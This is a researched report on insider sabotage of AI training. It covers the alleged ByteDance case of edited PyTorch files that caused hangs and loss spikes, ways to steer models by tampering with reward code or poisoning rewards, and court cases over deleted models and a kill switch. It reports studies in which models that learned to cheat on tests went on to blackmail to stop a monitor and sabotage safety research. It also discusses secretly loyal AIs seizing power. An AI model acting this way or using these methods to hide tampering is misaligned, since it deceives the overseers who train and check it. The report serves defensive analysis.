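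The run would suffer lasting harm only if it had large gradients that clipping would otherwise have caught. If a weight's gradient were 1 at every step except one, when it jumped to 100, clipping would make the spike almost harmless. Without clipping, the spike would distort AdamW's updates for many steps. Under PyTorch's default settings, AdamW keeps 90% of m, its running average of the gradient, and 99.9% of v, its running average of the squared gradient, from one step to the next. The spike makes the update 3.3 times its normal size, and updates stay too large for 14 steps. They then fall below half their normal size, because v still contains the spike, and stay there until about 1,200 steps after it.

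Many language models are trained with a v that fades faster, keeping only 95% of its value at each step. The same spike would then make the update smaller from the start, and learning would only slow down for a while. The press accounts do not give Goku's settings, but they report frequent jumps in its loss, so large gradients were probably common. On the published evidence, this edit would mostly have made other faults worse.

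### A process that misses its turn

If one process does not take part when the group exchanges gradients, the others wait until a time limit expires, and the job fails. 虎嗅网 reports that Tian's directory held four files named 18, 19, 20 and 21. The numbers were exponents in the odds that a process would behave as if it were outside the group, from one in 2^18 (262,144) to one in 2^21 (2,097,152).

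Even at odds this low, a large run can soon hit a skip because every process can skip at every step. If each of N processes skips with probability p at every step, the first skip comes after 1/(Np) steps on average. Suppose that p is 2^−20 and a step takes 5 seconds. A job with 512 processes then hangs after about 2,048 steps, or 2.8 hours. A test on a single machine with 8 processes would run for about 131,072 steps, or 7.6 days, before hanging.

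| Chance of skipping, per process and step | Average time to a hang, 512 processes | Average time to a hang, 8 processes | Chance that a one-hour test on 8 processes hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−18 | 43 minutes | 1.9 days | 2.2% |
| 2^−19 | 1.4 hours | 3.8 days | 1.1% |
| 2^−20 | 2.8 hours | 7.6 days | 0.5% |
| 2^−21 | 5.7 hours | 15.2 days | 0.3% |

An engineer who tests one machine on its own for an hour will almost certainly find nothing wrong. 虎嗅网 reports that machines which had malfunctioned in the full job passed their tests when they ran alone. Hardware faults also become more frequent as a job grows, so an engineer could not distinguish them from tampering by adding machines.

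The real arithmetic may differ, because 虎嗅网 gives the odds per communication, not per step. PyTorch combines gradients in blocks, so one step can involve dozens of communications. With 20 per step, the job with 512 processes would hang in less than nine minutes, far sooner than the colleagues say it did. Their figure of one failure every two or three hours would then mean that only a few machines had the altered file. For example, a single altered machine running 8 processes, with 60 communications per step, would hang the whole job about every three hours. The odds are therefore compatible with the reported failures, but this is only weak support because many other set-ups would also match.

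A hang wastes a lot of time partly because it is hard to notice. Wan, Liu et al. (2025) explain in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a hung job writes nothing to its logs until it reaches the time limit, typically 30 or 60 minutes. A job that hangs every 2.8 hours, saves a checkpoint every half hour and needs ten minutes to restart would lose between a quarter and a third of its time. That is serious, but training could still continue. If the colleagues are right that Goku could no longer run any meaningful experiments, the jumps in the training loss must have caused much of the damage.

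Two of the other alleged files are simpler. One ended selected jobs, which is close to what Tian admits doing to A. Another, according to 虎嗅网, replaced invalid numbers with zeros when a model's weights loaded. Invalid numbers normally spread through a model within a step or two and make the failure obvious, so removing them could let a ruined model train for days. Programmers sometimes do this for legitimate reasons, to keep a job running, and only one report describes what this file did. The colleagues also say that the scripts hid the fact that the altered files had been edited recently.

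### How often do honest runs fail?

Large training runs often break down. Meta's Llama 3 paper, as cited by 虎嗅网, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give a figure of 2.78 hours, probably because they include planned stops. Their paper covers two ByteDance runs on 9,600 GPUs each. One trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

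| Run | Unplanned interruptions | Average gap | Gap at the same rate on 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 4.1 days |
| ByteDance dense model, 9,600 GPUs | 155 in three months | 14 hours | 11 days |
| ByteDance mixture-of-experts model, 9,600 GPUs | 94 in one month | 7.7 hours | 6 days |

The right-hand column assumes that twice as many GPUs fail twice as often. This is reasonable for hardware, since Wan and colleagues found that failures usually affect single machines independently, but less so for software, because a small research team that rewrites its code every day can break a run of any size. The ByteDance counts cover incidents that the company's recovery system resolved, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Wan and colleagues also describe a 1,000-GPU job that started 28 times in ten days, or about every nine hours, though many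 of those restarts were deliberate.

Goku reportedly ran on about 100 machines. If each had 8 GPUs, as machines in ByteDance's large clusters do, a job that size would be interrupted every 2.6 days at Llama 3's rate. The colleagues' early figure, a failure every day or two, would not have looked strange in a new project. Their later figure, a failure every two or three hours, is 20 to 30 times Llama 3's rate. At Llama 3's rate, the job would have less than a one in ten billion chance of failing ten times in a day.

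If the colleagues remember the later months correctly, the failures were therefore too frequent to be bad luck, and something specific was wrong. A faulty network switch or a bug in newly written communication code can bring a job down every few hours, just as sabotage can, so the failure rate alone cannot show whether a person was responsible.

### Why the faults looked honest

Every symptom that the colleagues describe has a common innocent cause. In three months of ByteDance's records, covering 778,135 training jobs, Wan et al. counted 5,506 hangs, 9.9% of all incidents. They traced 26 hangs in the company's largest jobs to a cause, and 21 of those came from the infrastructure, so an engineer who sees a hang has good reason to check the network first.

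A fault that disappears after a restart is not suspicious either. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, retrying fixed 22.7% of failures, and reverting recent code changes fixed another 9.2%.

The abnormal machine among 100 looks even more like a known hardware problem, silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates wrongly without reporting an error. Wan and colleagues write that it can appear as a sudden jump in the loss, usually comes from one machine and is hard to reproduce. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. The chip maker's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters. If engineers are 90% sure that a machine has bad hardware and the tool finds nothing, they should still be 73% sure, even if the tool never raises a false alarm.

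Replacing the suspect machine could reinforce the mistaken belief that its hardware was bad, because the new machine comes with a clean copy of PyTorch and the fault disappears. To tell whether the hardware or the software was at fault, engineers would have to run the old machine's files on new hardware, or a fresh copy of the software on the old machine.

Restarting the program did not provide that fresh copy. In a GitHub reply on 16 October, quoted by 虎嗅网, the publisher of the colleagues' statement explained that the recovery system kept the same machines and did not download the container image again. An edited library therefore survived every restart. Working this way can save time. In tests of ByteDance's newer recovery system, Wan and colleagues found that updating code in place took about a minute, while a full restart took 8 to 13 minutes.

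Engineers' debugging habits also helped hide the alleged changes. Engineers told 虎嗅网 that they usually check their own project's code first and then any recently changed files. Few would start by reading the installed copy of PyTorch, a library that thousands of other teams use without trouble. One practitioner said that engineers suspect the hardware, the network, their own code and the data, but never a person. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's security staff watched for outside attacks and leaks, but did not monitor for an employee quietly sabotaging a colleague's experiment.

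### When to suspect a person

A high failure rate is a good reason to check the installed software, but not to accuse anyone. Engineers can tell tampering from malfunction mostly by moving parts of the setup and seeing where the fault reappears.

| Symptom | Usual honest cause | What would point to altered files |
|---|---|---|
| Images never match their captions | Bad settings, damaged download | Weights that differ from the public copy but have the same norm |
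| A jump in the loss that never repeats | Silent data corruption | Different batches in each rerun despite a fixed seed |
| One machine's loss drifts away | Faulty GPU | The fault follows the software to another machine |
| Random hangs | Network or switch fault | A process that was working normally but never joined the exchange |

An honest mistake can produce almost everything in the right-hand column, since researchers patch PyTorch themselves and forget to undo the changes. A team can therefore compare its installed libraries with the official release as routine maintenance, without naming a suspect, and the comparison will catch both forgotten patches and malicious edits.

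ByteDance's newer system, as Wan and colleagues describe it, responds to faults in a sensible order. It removes machines that fail their tests, retries the job, reverts recent code and finally repeats the job on different groups of machines to locate the faulty one. The designers allowed for human error, but the last step is meant for unknown faults such as silent data corruption. Reverting the project's code would not necessarily repair a library that someone had edited by hand on a running machine. If a fault persists after a retry and a code reversion, it is reasonable to check the installed files.

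The check is worth its cost even if sabotage is very rare. Suppose that one badly unstable project in a thousand has a saboteur, and that the instability wastes a quarter of 800 GPUs for two months. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the waste comes to about $580,000, so a check that would stop it is worth about $580 on average. Comparing a folder of files with the official release costs far less. Goku's team would have been justified in doing it as soon as failures came several times a day, and perhaps earlier.

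### A suspect in the debugging meetings

Rare faults are slow to find even when nobody interferes. If a job fails every day and a half on average, it must run without trouble for about four and a half days before engineers can be 95% confident that a repair worked. (An unrepaired job would have a chance of e^−3, or about 5%, of running that long by luck.) Testing five possible causes one after another would take more than three weeks. 凤凰网 says that even when Goku's training recovered after a change, the team could not tell whether it had solved the problem.

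This reasoning assumes that a fault does not respond to the search for it. A bad cable is unaffected by engineers' plans to test the network on Tuesday, but someone who hears the plan can pause on Tuesday and resume on Thursday, so that the team credits the network repair and then doubts it. The colleagues shared their findings with everyone because they trusted one another. If Tian used the meetings to decide when to pause and resume, as the colleagues allege, months of their tests were less informative than they thought, including the well-designed ones.

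The technical material supports this allegation less well than the others. Four files with different odds suggest that someone wanted to adjust how often jobs failed, but the author could have prepared them on the same day. Tian ran a large project in the same group, so it would have been natural for him to attend the meetings. To show that he adapted his code to what he heard, the colleagues or ByteDance would have to match dated versions of the scripts with chat messages and meeting notes from the same days.

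## What could an insider achieve by changing the reward code?

The changes alleged at ByteDance made training runs fail, so engineers kept looking for a cause. A run with an altered reward function can finish on time with normal-looking charts, because the optimizer works just as well with the wrong target. The chart of average reward doesn't reveal the change, since its values come from the altered function. To notice the change, someone has to read the code, read the model's answers or score them independently.

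Changing the reward code also gives an insider more control than corrupting the optimizer, which mostly makes a model worse, because the reward function determines which answers the model learns to prefer.

### A bonus for an unrelated feature

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty verifiers, give the formula by which a popular method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares a model's answers to the same question:

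A = (r − mean) / (std + ε)

Here r is an answer's score, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the scores in its group, and ε is a tiny constant. The advantage, A, sets how strongly training makes the answer more likely, or less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and the first two are correct. An insider then changes the reward code to add 0.5 to the score of any answer with an unrelated feature, such as a mention of a certain company. The second and third answers have this feature.

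| Answer | Correct | Has the feature | Normal score | Normal advantage | Altered score | Altered advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.45 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

Both correct answers still score higher than both wrong ones, so accuracy can keep improving. But answers that mention the company now have an average advantage of +0.45, and answers that don't have an average of −0.45. Both averages were zero before. The model therefore learns both to be correct and to mention the company. If the bonus were larger than 1, a wrong answer that mentioned the company would score higher than a correct one that did not.

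Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly amplify a small bonus. Four correct answers normally tie, so their advantages are all zero. If two of them get a bonus of just 0.01, the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the advantages become +1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers in the normal case. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, the same bonus would give advantages of only ±0.005. The bonus would also make tied groups much rarer, and a team that counts them could see the drop.

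### Where a small edit matters

OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early project that trained language models on people's ratings. Such training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward r:

R = r − β · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A penalty on this divergence keeps the text natural, and β sets the size of the penalty.

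While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because it also rewarded the model for drifting from its original behaviour. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, which evidently cancelled that part of the error. The model kept writing fluent text while training pushed it towards the lowest ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop a run.

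A reversed sign is too obvious for an insider who wants to steer a model unnoticed, since anyone who read a few of the resulting outputs would notice something was wrong. It also shows up in tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a model on calculation problems it had never seen, and the model's performance collapsed quickly when the rewards were inverted.

Changing the weights between reward terms is less conspicuous. Suppose one answer ignores a safety rule and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a more careful answer scores 0.6 and 1. With a safety weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.9 and 1.1, and the model learns to be careful. With a weight of 0.2, they are 0.9 and 0.8, and it learns to ignore the rule. Measured helpfulness would go up, and the edit would look like ordinary tuning. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast for rubrics, the lists of criteria by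 which a judge model scores an answer. Negated rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, but incomplete ones did damage only gradually. Removing a criterion is therefore likely to attract less attention than reversing it.

A verifier for mathematics also needs an answer parser, which finds the final answer in the text and converts it to a standard form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as equal. Legitimate parsers differ so much that a malicious edit could look like an ordinary difference. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers were given the same correct answers written in different forms, and the share they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. That was apparently a bug, but someone could add such an exception on purpose, and tests that used only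 smaller numbers would not reveal it.

Teams also tune the drift penalty, β. The 2019 project used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In theory, if training runs to completion and does not rescale the rewards, a bonus b multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(b/β). Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some feature that earns a hidden bonus of 0.05. Their share would rise to 15.5% with β = 0.1, and to 37% with β = 0.03. Lowering β therefore increases the effect of every flaw in the reward, including accidental ones.

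An insider could also replace the reward model's checkpoint with one that contains a planted preference, without changing any code. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which deals with models that covertly serve one person or organisation, cites a related experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026). They needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens conversations, and the classifier was still robust enough to pass adversarial testing. The experiment was not on a reward model, though reward models are also trained to judge text.

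An insider may be able to damage a model without a backdoor, by swapping a good reward model for an older, weaker one. They could later call the swap a mix-up. In one of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse than it was before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

### Random errors and learnable ones

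Training tolerates some wrong rewards surprisingly well. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, correct answers earn on average

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss 0 and a verifier with a reversed sign −1. As long as J is positive, theory predicts that the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly.

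Some experiments support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. But another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed only 30%. An insider who added random errors to the rewards therefore could not be sure of ruining the model.

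An error that follows a pattern can do far more damage, because the model may learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. In some runs, the verifier also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began mostly sound solutions with it. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them scored 1, so the model could learn little from the scores.

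When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write fake program code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The other word came with a polite opening, which does not interfere with arithmetic.

A verifier's error rate before training does not reliably predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even when the verifier had at first accepted very few wrong answers. It had accepted so few because the model had not yet learned what to exploit. An engineer who tested such a verifier on a sample of existing answers might find almost nothing wrong.

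Rejecting correct answers can also steer a model. When the verifier in these experiments rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic rejections mostly slowed training, and accuracy ended close to its normal level. A wrong reward can therefore change a model's behavior with little effect on its test score, although anyone who read the answers would have noticed the change of language.

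These experiments rewarded the trigger word as much as a correct answer. A smaller bonus, as in the example with four answers, keeps correctness worth more than the feature, so it should reduce accuracy less. However, Egashira and colleagues used only rewards of 0 and 1 and did not test this.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

A high test score does not show that the reward was right. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse.

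Researchers still disagree about the reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a rival explanation, that limiting the size of each update favours answers the model was already likely to give. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour if the starting model was already capable of it.

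Some of the apparent tolerance for wrong answer keys came from mislabeled data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers earlier researchers had used as a key were correct. With those removed, training on the wrong key left the model 8 to 10% less accurate than training on the right one. Training on random numbers as the answer key made the model worse than it had been before training.

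Zhu and Kang found that the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, apparently because the wrong answers came from the model's own typical mistakes and were easy to reproduce. Someone who compared the two runs by their reward charts would therefore have chosen the damaged model.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that real test suites repeat their errors on particular tasks, whereas many experiments use random errors. Such repeated errors can be fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi report on one study in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs. Training rewards rose by more than eight points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed. A loophole in the reward code therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn to use it.

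### The limits of steering by reward

A reward can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes writes. A run that samples 16 answers to each of 64 questions produces 1,024 answers per step. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand would come up in about 64% of steps, often enough for the reward to reinforce it, while one that appears in one answer in a billion would come up about once in a million steps. An insider would therefore find it hard to train a hidden response to a secret password through the reward function alone, because the training questions do not contain the password. The insider would have to alter the questions as well.

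The attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated, which alters the code that computes the loss, does not have this limit, because the altered code creates its own examples and supplies the desired output for each. Reinforcement learning also computes a loss, from the advantages, so an insider could in principle tamper with that calculation and leave the reward function untouched. A reviewer who checked only the reward function would miss the tampering.

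Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that automated tests in three popular code collections checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. The extra losses their code added required more computation, which slowed training, but the code could limit the slowdown by waiting until the model was nearly finished. An unexplained drop in speed late in a run is therefore worth investigating, even though most such drops have innocent causes.

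Theorists have worked out how large a change in the rewards must be to impose a chosen behaviour. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple agent that learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. An attacker can change every reward by at most Δ. Let g be the largest difference in value between the agent's best action and the one that the attacker wants, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agent gives to future rewards. The attack must fail if

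Δ < (1 − γ) · g / 2

and can succeed if

Δ > (1 + γ) · g / 2

With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.4, the attack fails if the attacker can change each reward by less than 0.02, and it can succeed if the attacker can change each by more than 0.38. The results don't settle what happens between those limits. If only the immediate reward counts, γ is 0 and both limits equal g/2. To make an agent prefer wrong answers worth 0 to correct ones worth 1, the attacker must then be able to change each reward by more than 0.5. A feature that doesn't affect correctness has a g of 0, so even a very small bonus is enough to make the agent prefer it. An insider would therefore find it much easier to add a harmless-looking preference than to make a model give wrong answers.

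Zhang and colleagues also compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which respond to what the agent has learned so far. Under certain conditions, the time an adaptive attack needs grows only as a power of the number of situations, while a fixed attack can need exponentially more time. Code that runs inside the training program can have access to what the agent has learned, which an outsider who only sends false feedback seldom knows.

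Another way to limit an attacker is to cap the total of all changes. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call a task attackable if an attack can succeed while this total grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The attacker changes only the rewards for actions they don't want the agent to take. As the agent stops trying those actions, the attacker has less to change. The method works only if some permitted set of rewards makes every action the attacker wants the best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the total change needed grows in proportion to the length of training, even against standard algorithms with no special defences.

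The proof covers tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features, and a language model's training may not meet that condition. The budget also matters less to an insider than to an outsider, because a dishonest user has to put some effort into each piece of false feedback, while an insider can change every reward in a run by editing one line. The insider is limited instead by the risk that somebody will notice.

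### Side effects on other behaviour

A narrow change to the reward can affect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that closely resembles reward tampering. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with another language model as the grader, and instructed the grader to reward inaccurate answers. They did separate runs for health, legal and car-repair advice, and for insecure code.

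The researchers then asked 44 other questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Such answers became more common as training continued, especially in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The reward was only a number, but it changed the model's behaviour far beyond the original subject.

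Rewarding a loophole can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and the prompt contained hints about how. As it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Its behavior in these scenarios did not worsen in runs where it never learned to cheat.

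Jose and Stastny were replicating a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged safety research. The effect is not universal. Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no general malice.

The wording of the training prompt also made a large difference. When Jose and Stastny added a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such a statement in the models they tested. If Jose and Stastny's result holds, an insider who deleted one sentence from a prompt file could do as much harm as one who changed the reward function.

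These side effects suit an insider who wants a badly behaved model, but they make it harder to plant one specific hidden behaviour, because ordinary safety tests are likely to detect general misbehaviour. Later training may also remove the effect. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues made a model misbehave by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then completely suppressed the misbehaviour with 200 harmless examples.

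### Secret loyalties

The most serious scenario involves a model with a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines this as a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, auditors or operators. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use such models to seize power, and advises developers to examine models, training data and training code for secret loyalties.

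*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario from Davidson (2026) in which secretly loyal AI systems take over AI research. They tamper with their successors' training to pass on their loyalty, and eventually seize power for their principal.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for a catastrophe caused by a secretly loyal AI. Training must produce the intended loyalty, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable enough and deployed in the right places to act on it. The essay predicts that the third condition will hold once AI can automate AI research. It argues that company leaders and governments are the greatest concern, and that an individual researcher is unlikely to be able to install a loyalty without substantial help from AI. An intern with access to one reward function is therefore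 unlikely to cause such a catastrophe.

The first condition again raises the problem of side effects. A model trained to favour one dictator might learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would reveal its loyalty. The essay cites two experiments with narrow loyalties that found no such spread. Those loyalties were much simpler than a long-term plan to seize power, so the experiments provide only limited support for the larger scenario.

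A loyalty also has to survive whatever training comes after it. If an attacker installs it in the ninth month of a year-long run, the remaining three months of normal training may erase it. The essay concludes that the attacker would have to either make the model resist later changes or install the loyalty near the end of training. But developers keep updating their models after release, so training has no clear end. The evidence on survival is mixed. Wang and colleagues easily removed the misbehaviour they had caused, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which deliberately hidden behaviour persisted through safety training.

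These discussions mostly assume that the attacker poisons data. Reward code seems a poor way to create a broad loyalty, because the scorer would have to detect service to the principal in many situations, and the model would have to behave that way before training could reinforce it. A slight preference for one company's products is far more realistic, because models already recommend products and a simple rule can count how often they recommend a particular one.

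The essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals that emerge by accident. Investigators can test how a model behaves towards likely principals, though this may not reveal a well-hidden loyalty. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 if all relevant company insiders are included. Developers can also compare models from different companies, since one attacker is unlikely to control them all. However, the essay also predicts that a single company will probably pull far ahead, which would weaken this defence.

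It also suggests monitoring what employees ask AI research assistants to do, on the assumption that an attacker would need the assistants' help. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to train a complex loyalty into a model, but it would not catch someone who changes a reward weight from 0.5 to 0.2 by hand.

### Known cases

No deliberate change to a reward function by an insider at an AI developer appears to be publicly documented. The 2019 sign reversal was an accident, and the ByteDance allegations concern other training code. The experiments with wrong rewards show what such a change could do, but researchers made those changes to study the effects.

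*A research agenda for secret loyalties* gives Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of a deployed model that favoured one person's opinions without saying so. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The research agenda does not claim that anyone trained Grok 4 to do this. Its clearest deliberate examples are small Qwen models that Lamerton and Roger (2026) experimentally fine-tuned to favour a principal in certain situations.

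The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A developer has little reason to publicise a change it caught, and may never notice one that did not affect test scores. It might also find the altered line and assume it was a mistake, because a reversed sign looks the same in the code whether it was deliberate or accidental.

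## Who else has sabotaged systems from inside, and how have courts treated it?

On 27 November 2024, Beijing police arrested an engineer at a company other than ByteDance who had deleted one department's AI models and training data. The courts sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. ByteDance's suit against Tian, which a Beijing court had accepted two days before the arrest, has so far produced only an award for breach of contract.

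### The Beijing deletion case

Chinese reports identify the engineer only by his surname, Wang. The fullest account is an article in the prosecutors' newspaper, *Procuratorial Daily*, which 华龙网 reprinted as *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). Wang joined the company in January 2024 to work on AI for short dramas. That summer his department moved to a new computing cluster, and the company told its staff three times that they would no longer be allowed to use the old one. Wang confirmed that he had read this, but his old login still worked.

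At about 4 pm on 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster and looked for his department's folder, which was no longer there. He opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its files, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He then used administrator rights to run a command that deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

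The folder held models that generate and render 3D objects, along with their training data. 华龙网 reports that Wang deleted 89 TB, while 新浪网 reports only that about 89 TB was affected. If he deleted all 89 TB at a steady rate, he destroyed about 5 TB an hour, so an alarm within the first hour could have saved more than 90% of the data. The games department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the files.

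Wang admitted the deletion but called it a mistake, saying he had thought the company no longer used the old cluster. Prosecutors examined his phone and found that he had agreed to train a model for an outsider, surnamed Gao, on the company's machines. They had discussed changes to the model on the morning of the deletion. Wang had also told Gao about someone who lost their job for using company GPUs. A month after the deletion, Wang wrote that he would dare to do it again.

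The prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for models he needed for this private work. The trial court accepted all their allegations, including this motive, on 4 March 2026. The published messages show that he was secretly using the company's GPUs and knew he could be dismissed for it, but none of them mentions the deletion, so the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one. His excuse is weak because the company had told his department only that it would lose access, and he had just opened another department's folder.

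On 26 June 2026 the appeal court upheld the sentence and the order to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, publicised the case on its WeChat account on 4 August, according to 每经网. So the official accounts come from the prosecution. *Procuratorial Daily* quotes the appeal ruling only briefly, on whether the evidence was sufficient and the sentence fair, and does not explain how the judges answered Wang's defence.

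The prosecutors also had to show that the law applied. Wang's offence was damaging a "computer information system", which Chinese rules define broadly as a system that processes data automatically. The models he deleted were still in development, but a technical expert advised the prosecutors that the training system itself met the definition, whether or not anyone had released a model from it. The prosecutors then held a seminar of lawyers and computer scientists, who agreed.

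### A developer with a kill switch

A better-documented American prosecution involves ordinary software. Davis Lu worked as a developer for an Ohio company from 2007 to 2019. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the local news site Cleveland.com, names the company as Eaton, which makes power-management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems.

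The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* describes Lu's methods. One piece of his code kept starting new threads, which are tasks that run in parallel inside a program, without ending them, until the server crashed or hung. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. His "kill switch" was designed to lock out every user if his own account was no longer active in the company's staff directory. It was triggered on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world.

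The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* states that the company dismissed him that day, while the other government release says it placed him on leave. Leave is more likely because both releases date the end of his employment to October.

The endless threads could have passed for a programming error, but not the kill switch, which Lu had named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Investigators also found that he had searched the internet for ways to gain higher privileges, hide processes and delete files quickly. On the day he had to return his laptop, he deleted encrypted data from it. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August, almost six years after the lockout, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

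Lu's case resembles those in *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney et al., 2005), a US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University study of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. Most of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion, and most of the attackers planned ahead. Many had already behaved in ways that worried people around them. In most cases, the victims noticed the attack only when a system visibly malfunctioned or stopped working.

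ByteDance says Tian resented how his team divided resources, which fits this pattern. Tian's own story of anger at a colleague also fits to some extent. Wang had no apparent grievance and seems to have wanted disk space, so a company that watched only for disgruntled staff would have missed him. The study also covers only attacks that somebody discovered and investigated, so its findings on detection may not hold for attacks that are harder to notice.

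### Why deletion led to prison

An employer can sue for breach of contract by showing that a worker broke an agreed rule. In a tort claim, it must show that a wrongful act caused a loss, and usually how large the loss was. A criminal case requires stronger proof, including proof of intent, but the police can seize phones and computers that an employer has no right to search.

Article 286 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to delete, alter or add to the data or programs in a computer information system, or to interfere with its functions, if the consequences are serious. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecuting body, a loss of at least 10,000 yuan counts as serious, and a loss of at least 50,000 yuan counts as especially serious, which carries a minimum sentence of five years. This would explain why Wang received a longer sentence than Lu for a loss of only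 about $31,000.

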